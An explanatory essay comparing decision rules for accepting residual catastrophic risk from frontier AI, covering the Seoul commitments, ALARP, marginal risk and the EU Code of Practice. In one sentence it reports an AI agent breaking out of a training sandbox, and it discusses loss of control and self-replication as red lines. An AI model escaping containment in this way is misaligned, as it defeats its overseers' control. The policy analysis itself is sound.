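# How frontier AI safety frameworks and the EU Code of Practice weigh catastrophic risk against benefits

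## Residual risk, benefits and the rules for deciding between them

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. For example, a model might help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or it might escape its operators' control. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a framework by mid-2024. Other developers have followed, and companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to do much the same. Many of the policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. The developer tests a new model against the thresholds, adds safeguards if the model has crossed one, and then decides whether to go ahead.

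That last decision is about residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Risk here means the probability of a harm combined with its severity, as in ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the standard known as ISO 14971. For a model that people can use, the residual risk is never zero. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that companies necessarily accept some risk when they train or release a frontier system, and give the example of a release that adds 0.01% to the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. The same is true in older industries. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wrote for its own staff, concedes that nobody can entirely eliminate the risk from an activity without stopping the activity. So a developer that publishes no test for acceptable risk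 still accepts risk with every release, without telling anyone how much it considers acceptable.

Risk managers call such tests acceptance criteria and normally write them before anyone has analysed a particular risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides the standard process into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The criteria are set during planning. Koessler and colleagues note that a company that has already built a model has strong incentives to find its risk acceptable in hindsight, and fixing the criteria beforehand makes that harder.

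### Four decision rules and one invented release

Suppose a developer is about to release a model. Its assessors estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that the release leads to a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, which makes the expected loss $1 billion. They estimate the benefits at $50 billion. No real assessment is this simple, and Koessler and colleagues describe estimates of AI risk as still highly unreliable, but simple numbers make it easier to see where the rules differ.

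Balancing means accepting a risk because the expected benefits outweigh it. Here the expected benefits are $50 billion and the expected harm is $1 billion, so the developer releases. It would still release if the assessors had understated the probability of harm by a factor of forty. The main worry about this rule is that a big enough estimate of the benefits will justify any risk. HSE, the regulator, raises this objection in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), its account of how it makes decisions, where it says that purely "utility-based" criteria put no upper bound on risk. HSE thinks society rejects some risks, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme.

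Under a fixed limit, benefits do not affect the individual decision. If the limit for a catastrophe of this size is 1 in 100,000, the developer is not allowed to release the model, even for benefits of $500 billion, because the estimated chance is ten times too high. A limit that holds however large the benefits is often called a red line. Aviation has limits of this type. US regulators want the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to stay below one in a billion per flight-hour.

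Benefits still matter under a fixed limit. Koessler and colleagues call them the key consideration in choosing what level of risk is acceptable, but whoever sets the limit weighs them once, in advance. The difficulty then lies in estimating the risk. If the assessors in the example revise their estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, a refusal becomes an approval, and it is hard to imagine evidence about a new model that would reliably distinguish the two figures. Koessler and colleagues worry that companies facing a limit will produce artificially low estimates. HSE reports the opposite complaint, that strict limits push assessors to focus on worst cases and so systematically overestimate risk. The direction of the error probably depends on who makes the estimate.

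"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, comes from British safety law. The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), about a timberman who died when the side of a mine roadway fell on him. The Court of Appeal held that a mine owner must avert a risk unless the owner can show that the sacrifice required (in money, time or trouble) is in "gross disproportion" to it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) contrasts this with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, where a company adopts a safety measure only if its benefits exceed its costs. Under ALARP, the company must adopt the measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly would not. HSE admits that there is no simple formula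 for cases in between, though the larger the initial risk, the further costs can exceed benefits before HSE considers them grossly disproportionate.

HSE sets this test inside a framework with three zones:

- In the unacceptable zone, the activity may not go ahead whatever its benefits, unless someone can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it.
- In the tolerable zone, people put up with the risk in order to secure benefits, on condition that it is as low as reasonably practicable.
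- In the broadly acceptable zone, the risk is about as small as those people ignore in daily life, and the regulator does not usually ask for more.

So ALARP in practice is a hybrid, with a fixed limit at the top and a weighted comparison underneath it.

Suppose the invented release falls in the tolerable zone, and the developer could add a $200 million safeguard that halves the risk. The safeguard would lower the chance to 1 in 20,000 and remove $500 million of expected loss, so the developer must add it before release. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would give the same answer, but it differs from ALARP on later safeguards. Suppose more are available at the same price, each halving the remaining risk. The second removes $250 million of expected loss and still pays for itself. The third removes only $125 million. A company doing ordinary cost-benefit analysis would stop before adding it,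 while under ALARP the company would probably have to continue, since a cost of 1.6 times the gain is hard to call grossly disproportionate. The fourth removes $62.5 million for $200 million, and reasonable people could disagree about whether ALARP requires it. Yet the chance would fall below the fixed limit of 1 in 100,000 only with the fourth safeguard, which would bring it to 1 in 160,000.

Those sums do not include the $50 billion of benefit. A developer that balances the release as a whole can skip the first safeguard, because $50 billion exceeds $1 billion with or without it. ALARP prevents this by comparing the cost of each safeguard with the risk it removes. This seems to be the rule's most useful feature for AI, where a model's claimed benefits can far exceed the cost of almost any precaution.

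Critics whom Koessler and colleagues cite find ALARP vague, and some think it leads to harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the release sits in the tolerable zone. HSE treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. A $10 trillion catastrophe is far worse, so a comparable limit would presumably be far stricter, and the release might belong in the intolerable zone. This comparison is loose because HSE applies its figure directly only to major industrial installations.

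*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers might argue formally that a system is safe, points out that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe makes the severity look infinite. It offers ALARP as a way to ease the problem, but it is hard to see how ALARP could do this alone. If the loss is infinite, so is the value of any reduction in its probability, and no finite cost is ever disproportionate. Someone has to put a finite figure on the catastrophe or fall back on established good practice, which is how HSE settles the great majority of cases. But HSE warns that a new technology may have no relevant good practice.

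The rules so far use absolute risk, which is the full risk from a model regardless of what other developers do. Marginal risk is what the model adds to the risk already posed by other available models and tools. Suppose rival models already account for nine tenths of the 1 in 10,000 risk in the example. The release then adds a risk of only 1 in 100,000, the expected loss from it is $100 million, and a developer using a marginal test goes ahead. The release also just meets the fixed limit of 1 in 100,000, which it failed when measured by absolute risk. If a developer publishes a limit without naming the baseline, the absolute risk it allows could therefore differ by a factor of ten in this example.

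The argument for counting this way depends on substitution, which is much more plausible for misuse than for loss of control. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's model, withholding this one protects nobody from that terrorist. But a rival's model that might escape control does not make one's own model any less likely to escape, so the two risks add up. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure that first estimates a baseline and then the risk that language models add to it, with the caveat that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. Its baseline is also a world in which nobody uses language models, so the developer could not subtract the nine tenths that come from rival models.

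Marginal tests can also let absolute risk accumulate over successive releases. Suppose every developer may release a model if existing models already pose at least nine tenths of the resulting risk. Each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next, so ten releases in a row can nearly triple the absolute risk even though each one passes the test.

### What a written rule looks like elsewhere

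ISO requires each medical device manufacturer to set objective criteria for acceptable risk and to define in its risk management plan how it will judge the overall residual risk, but it does not specify acceptable levels. It counts only good effects on a person's health, on the management of patients or on public health as benefits, which excludes profit. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the risks of a device must also be acceptable "when weighed against the benefits to the patient", and manufacturers must reduce them as far as possible without worsening the ratio of benefit to risk. Weighing risks against benefits suits medical devices fairly well because the patient who carries most of the risk is the one who stands to gain, whereas a catastrophe from an AI model could harm people who never used it.

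In the United States, reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weigh a medical device's benefits and risks themselves after the manufacturer has done so. FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) explains how they do this and includes the worksheet they fill in. One of its cases concerns an implanted heart monitor that saved patients about three days in hospital but required a two-day hospital stay to implant. Similar devices on the market needed no implantation. The agency decided that the net saving of one day did not outweigh the risk of surgical complications, and found the device not approvable. An outsider can follow this reasoning and identify the specific step they disagree with.

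British safety regulation comes closer to a numerical rule. For the risk of death, HSE sets the upper boundary of the tolerable zone at 1 in 1,000 per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom the risk is imposed. The lower boundary is 1 in a million for both groups. In 2001 HSE also valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, meaning that an average person would pay about £10 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. HSE calls the limits guidelines and says they rarely constrain companies, because most British industries do much better. Even so, a company can use them to judge roughly how tolerable its risks are. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still treats the tolerability of risk framework as central to its decisions. HSE, which is reviewing its guidelines for inspectors, said in June 2025 that it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

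A developer can score residual risk and still lack a rule of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' policies against a list of risk management practices. One policy gives every model a risk score from 1 to 5, before and after safeguards, but sets no score at which the remaining risk becomes too high. It earned 3% for setting a risk tolerance. The evaluation notes that the developer could easily have set one by stating a number that the scores after safeguards must stay below, although the developer would then have had to justify that number.

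### Three questions for every document

A decision rule may set a number, either a limit, such as 1 in 10,000 per year, or an exchange rate between harm and benefit, such as £1 million per death prevented. A limit must also specify whether it applies to absolute or marginal risk, because the invented release passes under one and fails under the other.

Different fields give the decision about residual risk to different people. Under ISO 14971 the manufacturer of a medical device judges the residual risk, and in the United States a public agency then decides whether the device may go on sale. British employers make the first judgement about what is reasonably practicable, and they bear the burden of proof. For an AI model, a chief executive, a committee, a board or a regulator might decide, and it matters whether the people who decide also assessed the risk.

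HSE's inspectors can check an employer's judgement and dispute it, and a court can overrule it. The FDA publishes summaries of some of its decisions. To check the invented release, an outsider would need the 1 in 10,000, $10 trillion and $50 billion figures, the list of safeguards the developer considered and rejected, and some grounds for believing each of them.

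## The Seoul commitments and limits that hold whatever the benefits

On 21 May 2024, at an AI safety summit in Seoul, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists all sixteen. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada, Zhipu.ai from China, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. A few more joined later. The commitments are voluntary. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

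In paragraph II of the Seoul commitments, the signatories promise to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to explain how they chose them. In paragraph IV, they promise to continue developing and deploying a model only if they assess that its residual risk would stay below those thresholds, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risk below them.

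The Seoul commitments use the word "benefit" once, in a paragraph about transparency. A company may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or reveal commercial secrets, to a degree disproportionate to the "societal benefit". The signatories therefore adopted a balancing test for disclosure but not for development. In the preamble, they promise to develop AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges, but the text does not connect this aim to the thresholds. On its face, paragraph IV sets a fixed limit. A company could still consider benefits earlier, when it decides which risks are intolerable, because the text does not define "intolerable".

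The text also does not set a numerical threshold or specify whether the thresholds apply to absolute or marginal risk. Each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government "as appropriate", and then assesses its own models against them. The text requires that it be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Companies are also asked to explain how, "if at all", external actors take part in the assessment, and a company could apparently comply by explaining that they do not.

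### Triggers and red lines

Developers often use "threshold" in a weaker sense than the one in paragraph IV, to mean a point at which the developer does more work and then carries on. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, describes thresholds as points at which a model's potential risks warrant "deeper inspection" and, in some cases, heightened safeguards. Anthropic likewise writes, in a July 2026 account of how it meets its voluntary commitments, that it will add security and deployment safeguards when models reach certain capability thresholds.

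A red line applies to what remains after that work. If the residual risk is still too high, the developer stops, whatever the benefits.

The invented release in the previous section has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe and a series of safeguards that each halve the risk. A developer with only a trigger might add the three safeguards that its policy lists and release the model at 1 in 80,000. A developer with a red line at 1 in 100,000 would have to find a fourth safeguard or give up the release. As long as safeguards are good enough, the two developers behave identically, so an outsider cannot tell from ordinary releases which rule a company follows. The outsider has to read what the company has written about the case where safeguards fail.

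### How far the signatories have kept the promise

The deadline was the Paris summit in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen companies had not fulfilled every part of the promise, and named Mistral AI, Meta and xAI among them. Several later caught up, and by December 2025 *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, listed twelve signatories with published frameworks, including Meta and xAI. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

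In Paragraph II, companies also promised to explain how they decided on their thresholds. This is harder than publishing a framework, and even the leading developers fell short. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds. Google DeepMind attributed its own to "ongoing analysis" without giving details.

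No signatory seems to have publicly invoked paragraph IV to abandon a model, but two paused or postponed training in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after an agent broke out of a sandbox (an isolated environment for training). *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Neither account links the decision to a threshold of intolerable risk. Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, but it still lists the Seoul commitments among those it is meeting or working towards.

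In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its framework, in one of its models. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, written for the campaign group ControlAI, adds that OpenAI had reportedly just dismantled the team that makes such assessments. A critical capability does not by itself break the Seoul promise, since safeguards might still bring the residual risk below the threshold. But paragraph IV lets a company proceed only if it assesses that the risk stays below the threshold, which, read literally, means that a company that cannot tell has to stop.

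Competition makes this difficult for a company acting alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American developers increasingly agree that progress may soon make a slowdown necessary, but believe no single lab can risk going first. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework that could slow development.

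### Proposals to make the limits concrete

In Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on identifying thresholds for severe risks. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, later proposed thresholds in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). These cover selected risks in eight categories, which range from weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks to deception, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. The researchers advise developers to compare a model with a suitable base case, to consider each outcome's probability together with its severity, and to leave a safety margin between the assessed risk and the limit to cover uncertainty. They also recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds, because waiting for better data could mean setting none in time.

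The list is so broad that the harms on it need different kinds of limits. Deployed models already produce some discriminatory output, so a red line for discrimination can only set how much is intolerable. Even one use of a biological weapon that kills millions would be intolerable, so the limit there has to apply to its probability.

In the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Their examples include giving AI systems control over nuclear weapons and building systems that can replicate themselves without human approval. Many of these lines prohibit a use or a type of system outright, so nobody has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. An inspector could establish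 whether an AI system has launch authority much more easily than whether a general-purpose chatbot gives too much help to someone building a weapon, which is the sort of question developers face at most releases.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman name scientific discoveries, new treatments and cyber defence as reasons to keep building smarter AI, but not as grounds for crossing a limit. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

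They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text before its later rounds of training. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives figures from an essay by Jakub Pachocki, who first made the proposal. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code, and OpenAI's models began to resolve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the two losses are equivalent to choosing each fragment from an average of about 2.7 and 2.1 equally likely options. Pachocki expects the next major change in capability at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, so a useful limit would have to distinguish quite small differences in loss.

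Altman and Brockman do not specify the first limit. They write that it should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but Constantin points out that they name nobody to check compliance and no consequence for breaking the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the post, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is too harsh as an objection to the principle, because a limit that moves only after a developer has met a stated condition can still stop developers who have not met it. But nobody has yet stated the condition precisely enough for the limit to stop any developer.

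Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One drawback is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. The Rupture Brief notes that, in Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, yet score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. If developers could not lower the loss any further, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns might be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so figures from different companies cannot be compared.

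Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among models whose weights are public, capability at a constant perplexity rises 52% as fast as it does at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If so, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading closed models, and a cap would give developers a new reason to improve everything except perplexity. A cap could therefore delay a dangerous capability, but it probably could not serve as a red line without a second limit on what the finished model can do.

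Kaplan's post also raises the possibility of independent testers and of evaluators embedded in the companies. Both would help with a weakness the Seoul commitments share, that each developer judges itself.

### Should benefits ever justify crossing a limit?

Supporters of red lines often argue that some catastrophes can't be undone. *Stop!* (Ralston, 2026), a plea to the people building frontier AI, argues that if humanity loses control of AI, it may never regain it. Weighing risks against benefits works best for someone who can make many bets and survive the losses. If each release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe, the chance over a hundred releases is about 1 in 100, and no later gains could make up for the loss.

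Someone who favours balancing can reply that the calculation merely put too low a value on the future. If losing the whole future counts as $1,000 trillion instead of $10 trillion, the expected loss from the invented release rises from $1 billion to $100 billion. That exceeds the $50 billion of benefits, so balancing also leads to a refusal. This reply seems correct, but it requires a defensible figure for the permanent loss of human control, and nobody has one. Irreversibility is a good reason for a red line mainly because that figure is missing.

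Red lines also remove the temptation to exaggerate benefits, because no benefit can justify crossing one. Without a red line, a developer that wants to release a model has an interest in finding large benefits, and a forecast of future cures or economic growth is very hard to refute. Even with a red line, the developer still has an interest in underestimating the risk.

A red line should also be easier to check, because an outsider has to examine only the risk estimate and the limit, not the benefits. How much easier depends on what the limit measures. Perplexity is simple to calculate but only loosely related to danger. People care about the probability of catastrophe, which cannot be measured directly. A developer could make a limit on that probability easier to check by publishing in advance which test results would count as a breach, but this would miss dangers that the tests do not cover.

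A limit of 1 in 100,000 allows small risks by design, so it avoids the most obvious objection to limits that hold whatever the benefits, which is that every action carries some tiny risk of catastrophe. That objection does defeat an absolute ban on risk. Such a ban would prohibit every release, and it might also prohibit withholding a model that would have helped defenders stop a cyberattack.

Any particular threshold is partly arbitrary, including the choice of 1 in 100,000 over 1 in 90,000. Koessler and colleagues compare risk thresholds to the number of hot days that make a heatwave. The underlying quantity is continuous, and people draw a line through it because they need to make decisions. Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way and still useful. Unreliable risk estimates are a bigger problem than the choice of figure. It helps to add a safety margin, since a developer could require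 even a pessimistic estimate to fall below the threshold, but this also blocks some releases that were safe enough.

The most serious of the three objections is that people die when benefits are forgone. Suppose a model would prevent 20,000 deaths a year through better diagnosis, and a red line delays it by six months. The delay leads to 10,000 deaths. If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that kills 50 million people, the expected toll is 5,000, so the red line causes more deaths than it prevents in expectation. If the catastrophe would kill 500 million, the expected toll is 50,000 and the delay is justified. The red line requires the same delay in both cases, which is a real defect if anyone can tell the cases apart.

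Ralston answers that specialised systems, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold and self-driving cars, can save lives without the dangerous capabilities, and that people have barely begun to use the models that already exist. This reduces the benefits lost to a red line, but some presumably need more capable general models. The loss also depends on how long a refusal lasts. Most of the benefits arrive six weeks late if a developer finds an adequate safeguard within six weeks, and never arrive if nobody finds one.

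A developer can combine red lines with balancing by setting a limit on the probability of catastrophe and weighing benefits against risks only below it, much as HSE combines an intolerable zone with ALARP. The hypothetical release meets the limit once it has its fourth safeguard. The developer may then compare an expected loss of $62.5 million with benefits of $50 billion, less $800 million for the safeguards, and so goes ahead. A trivial product with the same risk and only $40 million of benefits would meet the limit but fail the comparison.

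This combination deals with the objection about tiny risks and lets benefits count in most decisions. It does not help the patients who would have benefited from a model above the limit. Someone who wants to save them has to argue for a higher limit before the next model arrives, when no particular product or revenue depends on the decision.

The Seoul commitments contain the first half of this rule. If a release is below the signatory's own threshold, the signatory does not have to show that the release has any benefits or that it has reduced the risk as far as it reasonably could. The thresholds apply to "a model or system" separately, not to the combined risk from all of them. If twenty companies each released five models a year, and each model was exactly at a threshold of a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, the combined chance would be about 1 in 1,000 per year without any company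 breaking its commitments.

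## The EU Code of Practice and its test for acceptable systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and mitigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from those models' capabilities. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It does not specify how low the risk must be after mitigation. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice to help companies comply. According to the Commission's page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the Code can follow it to show that they meet their obligations under the Act.

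The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, written by nine independent experts including Samwald and Bengio, is the only one of the Code's three chapters that deals with systemic risk. It sets out ten commitments. Under Commitment 4, signatories promise to specify what makes a systemic risk acceptable, determine whether their model meets that test, and decide on that basis whether to continue developing, selling or using it.

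### From an estimate to a decision

Under Commitment 1, a signatory adopts a safety framework that describes and justifies its acceptance criteria. It must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model in this class, and at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. It may revise the criteria later, so it could loosen them after an unfavourable result. It would have to explain the change in a changelog and send the new version of the framework to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, within five business days.

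The signatory then identifies the systemic risks from its model (Commitment 2) and analyses each one (Commitment 3). It must always include four "specified" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Measure 3.4 requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each risk, but the estimate need not be a number. Samwald and colleagues accept a one-word score such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair of ratings such as an unlikely probability with a high impact, or a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. The invented release in the earlier sections has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. If its developer reports a probability of 0.005%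 to 0.02%, an outsider can compare this with a limit of 1 in 100,000 (0.001%) and see that the release fails. The outsider can't make this comparison if the developer reports only "unlikely", which might mean 1 in 100 to one assessor and 1 in 10,000 to another.

Under Measure 4.1, the signatory defines systemic risk tiers for each risk and compares its estimate to them. These tiers are the Code's version of capability thresholds. The signatory must define them by what a model can do, but it may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For example, a developer might define a cyber tier as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help, and measure it with attacks on simulated networks.

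These tiers alone do not determine whether a risk is acceptable. Two models could both reach the cyber tier but pose very different risks because one developer vets its customers and the other lets anyone download the model. Signatories must therefore also describe how they will use the tiers and justify how this use ensures that each risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. A developer could set a numerical limit at this step, but Measure 4.1 does not require one. The glossary does not define "acceptable", and it defines acceptance criteria circularly, as the criteria that signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable.

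The reference to overall risk improves on the Seoul commitments. If a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe from each of the four specified risks, the combined chance is about 1 in 25,000, and a signatory has to explain why the combined figure is acceptable too. But this applies to one model at a time, so nobody has to add up the risk from all of a company's models or from the whole industry.

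Signatories must leave a safety margin when they apply their criteria. It has to allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and people getting round the safeguards. The Code does not set the size of the margin. Suppose the developer of the invented release has a limit of 1 in 100,000 and adopts a margin of a factor of two, so it needs an estimate of 1 in 200,000 or lower. The four safeguards described earlier bring the risk to 1 in 160,000, which is within the limit but not by the required margin, so the developer needs a fifth safeguard, which costs another $200 million. A developer that thinks its estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten would need a much larger margin, and a factor of ten does not seem excessive given how unreliable such estimates are.

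Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed only if they have determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or foreseeably soon won't be, the signatory must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. Measure 4.2 contains no equivalent of the Seoul promise not to develop a model "at all" when no safeguards suffice. In practice the result is similar, since a developer that never finds adequate safeguards can't meet its own criteria for proceeding.

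This promise covers development and internal use as well as release. However, signatories must complete the full assessment only before putting a model on the market and when certain changes undermine an earlier assessment. During development, they may rely on lighter tests unless the results show that more testing is needed. A company that keeps a powerful model for its own researchers might therefore go a long time without fully determining whether the risk is acceptable.

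Finally, under Measure 7.2, the signatory explains to the AI Office in a Model Report why the risks are acceptable, which safety margins it used, under what foreseeable conditions this justification would fail, and how it decided to proceed. Signatories may sometimes submit the rest of the report up to 15 business days late, but not this justification.

The Code does not specify whether systemic risk is absolute or marginal. The repeated phrase "systemic risks stemming from the model" suggests absolute risk, and so does the definition of loss of control, which makes no comparison with other models. For weapons and cyberattacks, the definitions include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors. Whether a model lowers a barrier depends on how high the barrier already was, so a signatory could reasonably subtract whatever help people can get elsewhere. Commitment 6,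 on security, explicitly exempts a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of a model that anyone can download, since there would be little point in protecting it from theft. A company that limits absolute risk and one that limits marginal risk could probably both claim to follow the Code.

### Benefits in the final text

Measures 4.1, 4.2 and 7.2 do not mention benefits. A signatory does not have to show that its model has any, and nothing in these measures expressly allows it to offset risks against them. The appendices, which list types of harm, dangerous capabilities, tests and security controls, do not mention benefits either. The chapter's only reference to benefits is in recital (f), one of the introductory statements that guide how signatories read the commitments. In it, signatories recognise the value of developing safeguards that address biosecurity risks "without unduly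 reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

Recital (f) is about the choice between safeguards. For example, a developer might be able to make a model safe either by removing most of its biology knowledge or by blocking a small set of dangerous requests. If both reduce the risk to the same level, recital (f) favours the second. It does not suggest that a developer may accept a higher risk because the model is good at biology.

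Some other passages sound like balancing, but on closer reading most of them are about something else:

- Under recital (c), assessment and mitigation should be "proportionate to the risks". The effort has to match the danger, and the recital goes on to mention the level of detail in documentation and reporting. It makes no comparison between danger and usefulness.
- Recital (g) recognises the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment". This favours caution about poorly understood risks, although its only stated application is that signatories should extrapolate current trends when they identify risks.
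- Under Measure 8.3, signatories must ensure that the people responsible for risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk".

The binding text comes closest to weighing risk against benefit in Measure 8.3, which uses the word "balanced". Judging by the examples that follow, the word seems to describe an attitude that neither ignores nor exaggerates risk, rather than a comparison of risk with benefit. The examples include letting staff challenge decisions, giving risk assessors enough independence, and setting incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment.

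### How the drafts changed

Benefits had a much larger role in the first version. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published that November, asked signatories to state the conditions under which they would not proceed with a model. Sub-Measure 14.2 also asked them to state the conditions under which they could then proceed, such as implementing "better safety and security mitigations" or presenting a cost-benefit analysis. Sub-Measure 13.5 required them to record any such analysis in a report on the model, and Sub-Measure 13.6 required enough detail for someone independent to assess the methods.

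The first draft therefore allowed developers to weigh risks against benefits in the most controversial place, above their own stopping point. It also contained something close to a red line, because Measure 12 required safeguards to keep systemic risks below an "intolerable" level. Signatories then had to describe how they would reduce risk further. This resembles HSE's combination of an intolerable zone with ALARP. The draft did not make clear whether a cost-benefit analysis could excuse a risk above the intolerable level or only one below it.

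The final Code omits both the cost-benefit clause and the word "intolerable". Signatories now have a single test, whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not expressly require them to reduce a risk further once it passes, so a developer whose risk is just under its own limit could decline a cheap safeguard that would halve it.

The final Code also dropped several smaller references to benefits. In explanatory boxes, the first draft and the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which followed in December, called for rules that fit different companies and ways of distributing models, "taking into account both benefits and risks". Both drafts acknowledged that many dangerous capabilities have beneficial uses, and the second added a note protecting legitimate research and beneficial applications in fields related to weapons. The final lists of capabilities and risks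 contain neither statement. The first draft also copied the balancing test for disclosure from the Seoul commitments, but the final rule on publication lets companies remove sensitive material without applying that test.

The drafters also added the precautionary principle, which first appears in the second draft, and the sentence in recital (f) about keeping beneficial capabilities. That sentence came after the second draft, where the corresponding principle covered only finding less burdensome ways to achieve the same safety. Overall, the drafters removed benefits as a reason to accept risk but kept them as a reason to choose precise safeguards.

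The clause removed from the first draft would have required a developer that relied on benefits to write down its analysis. Without it, a developer whose executives were privately swayed by expected benefits can submit a justification that discusses only risk, although Measure 7.2 of the final Code does require it to describe how it made the decision.

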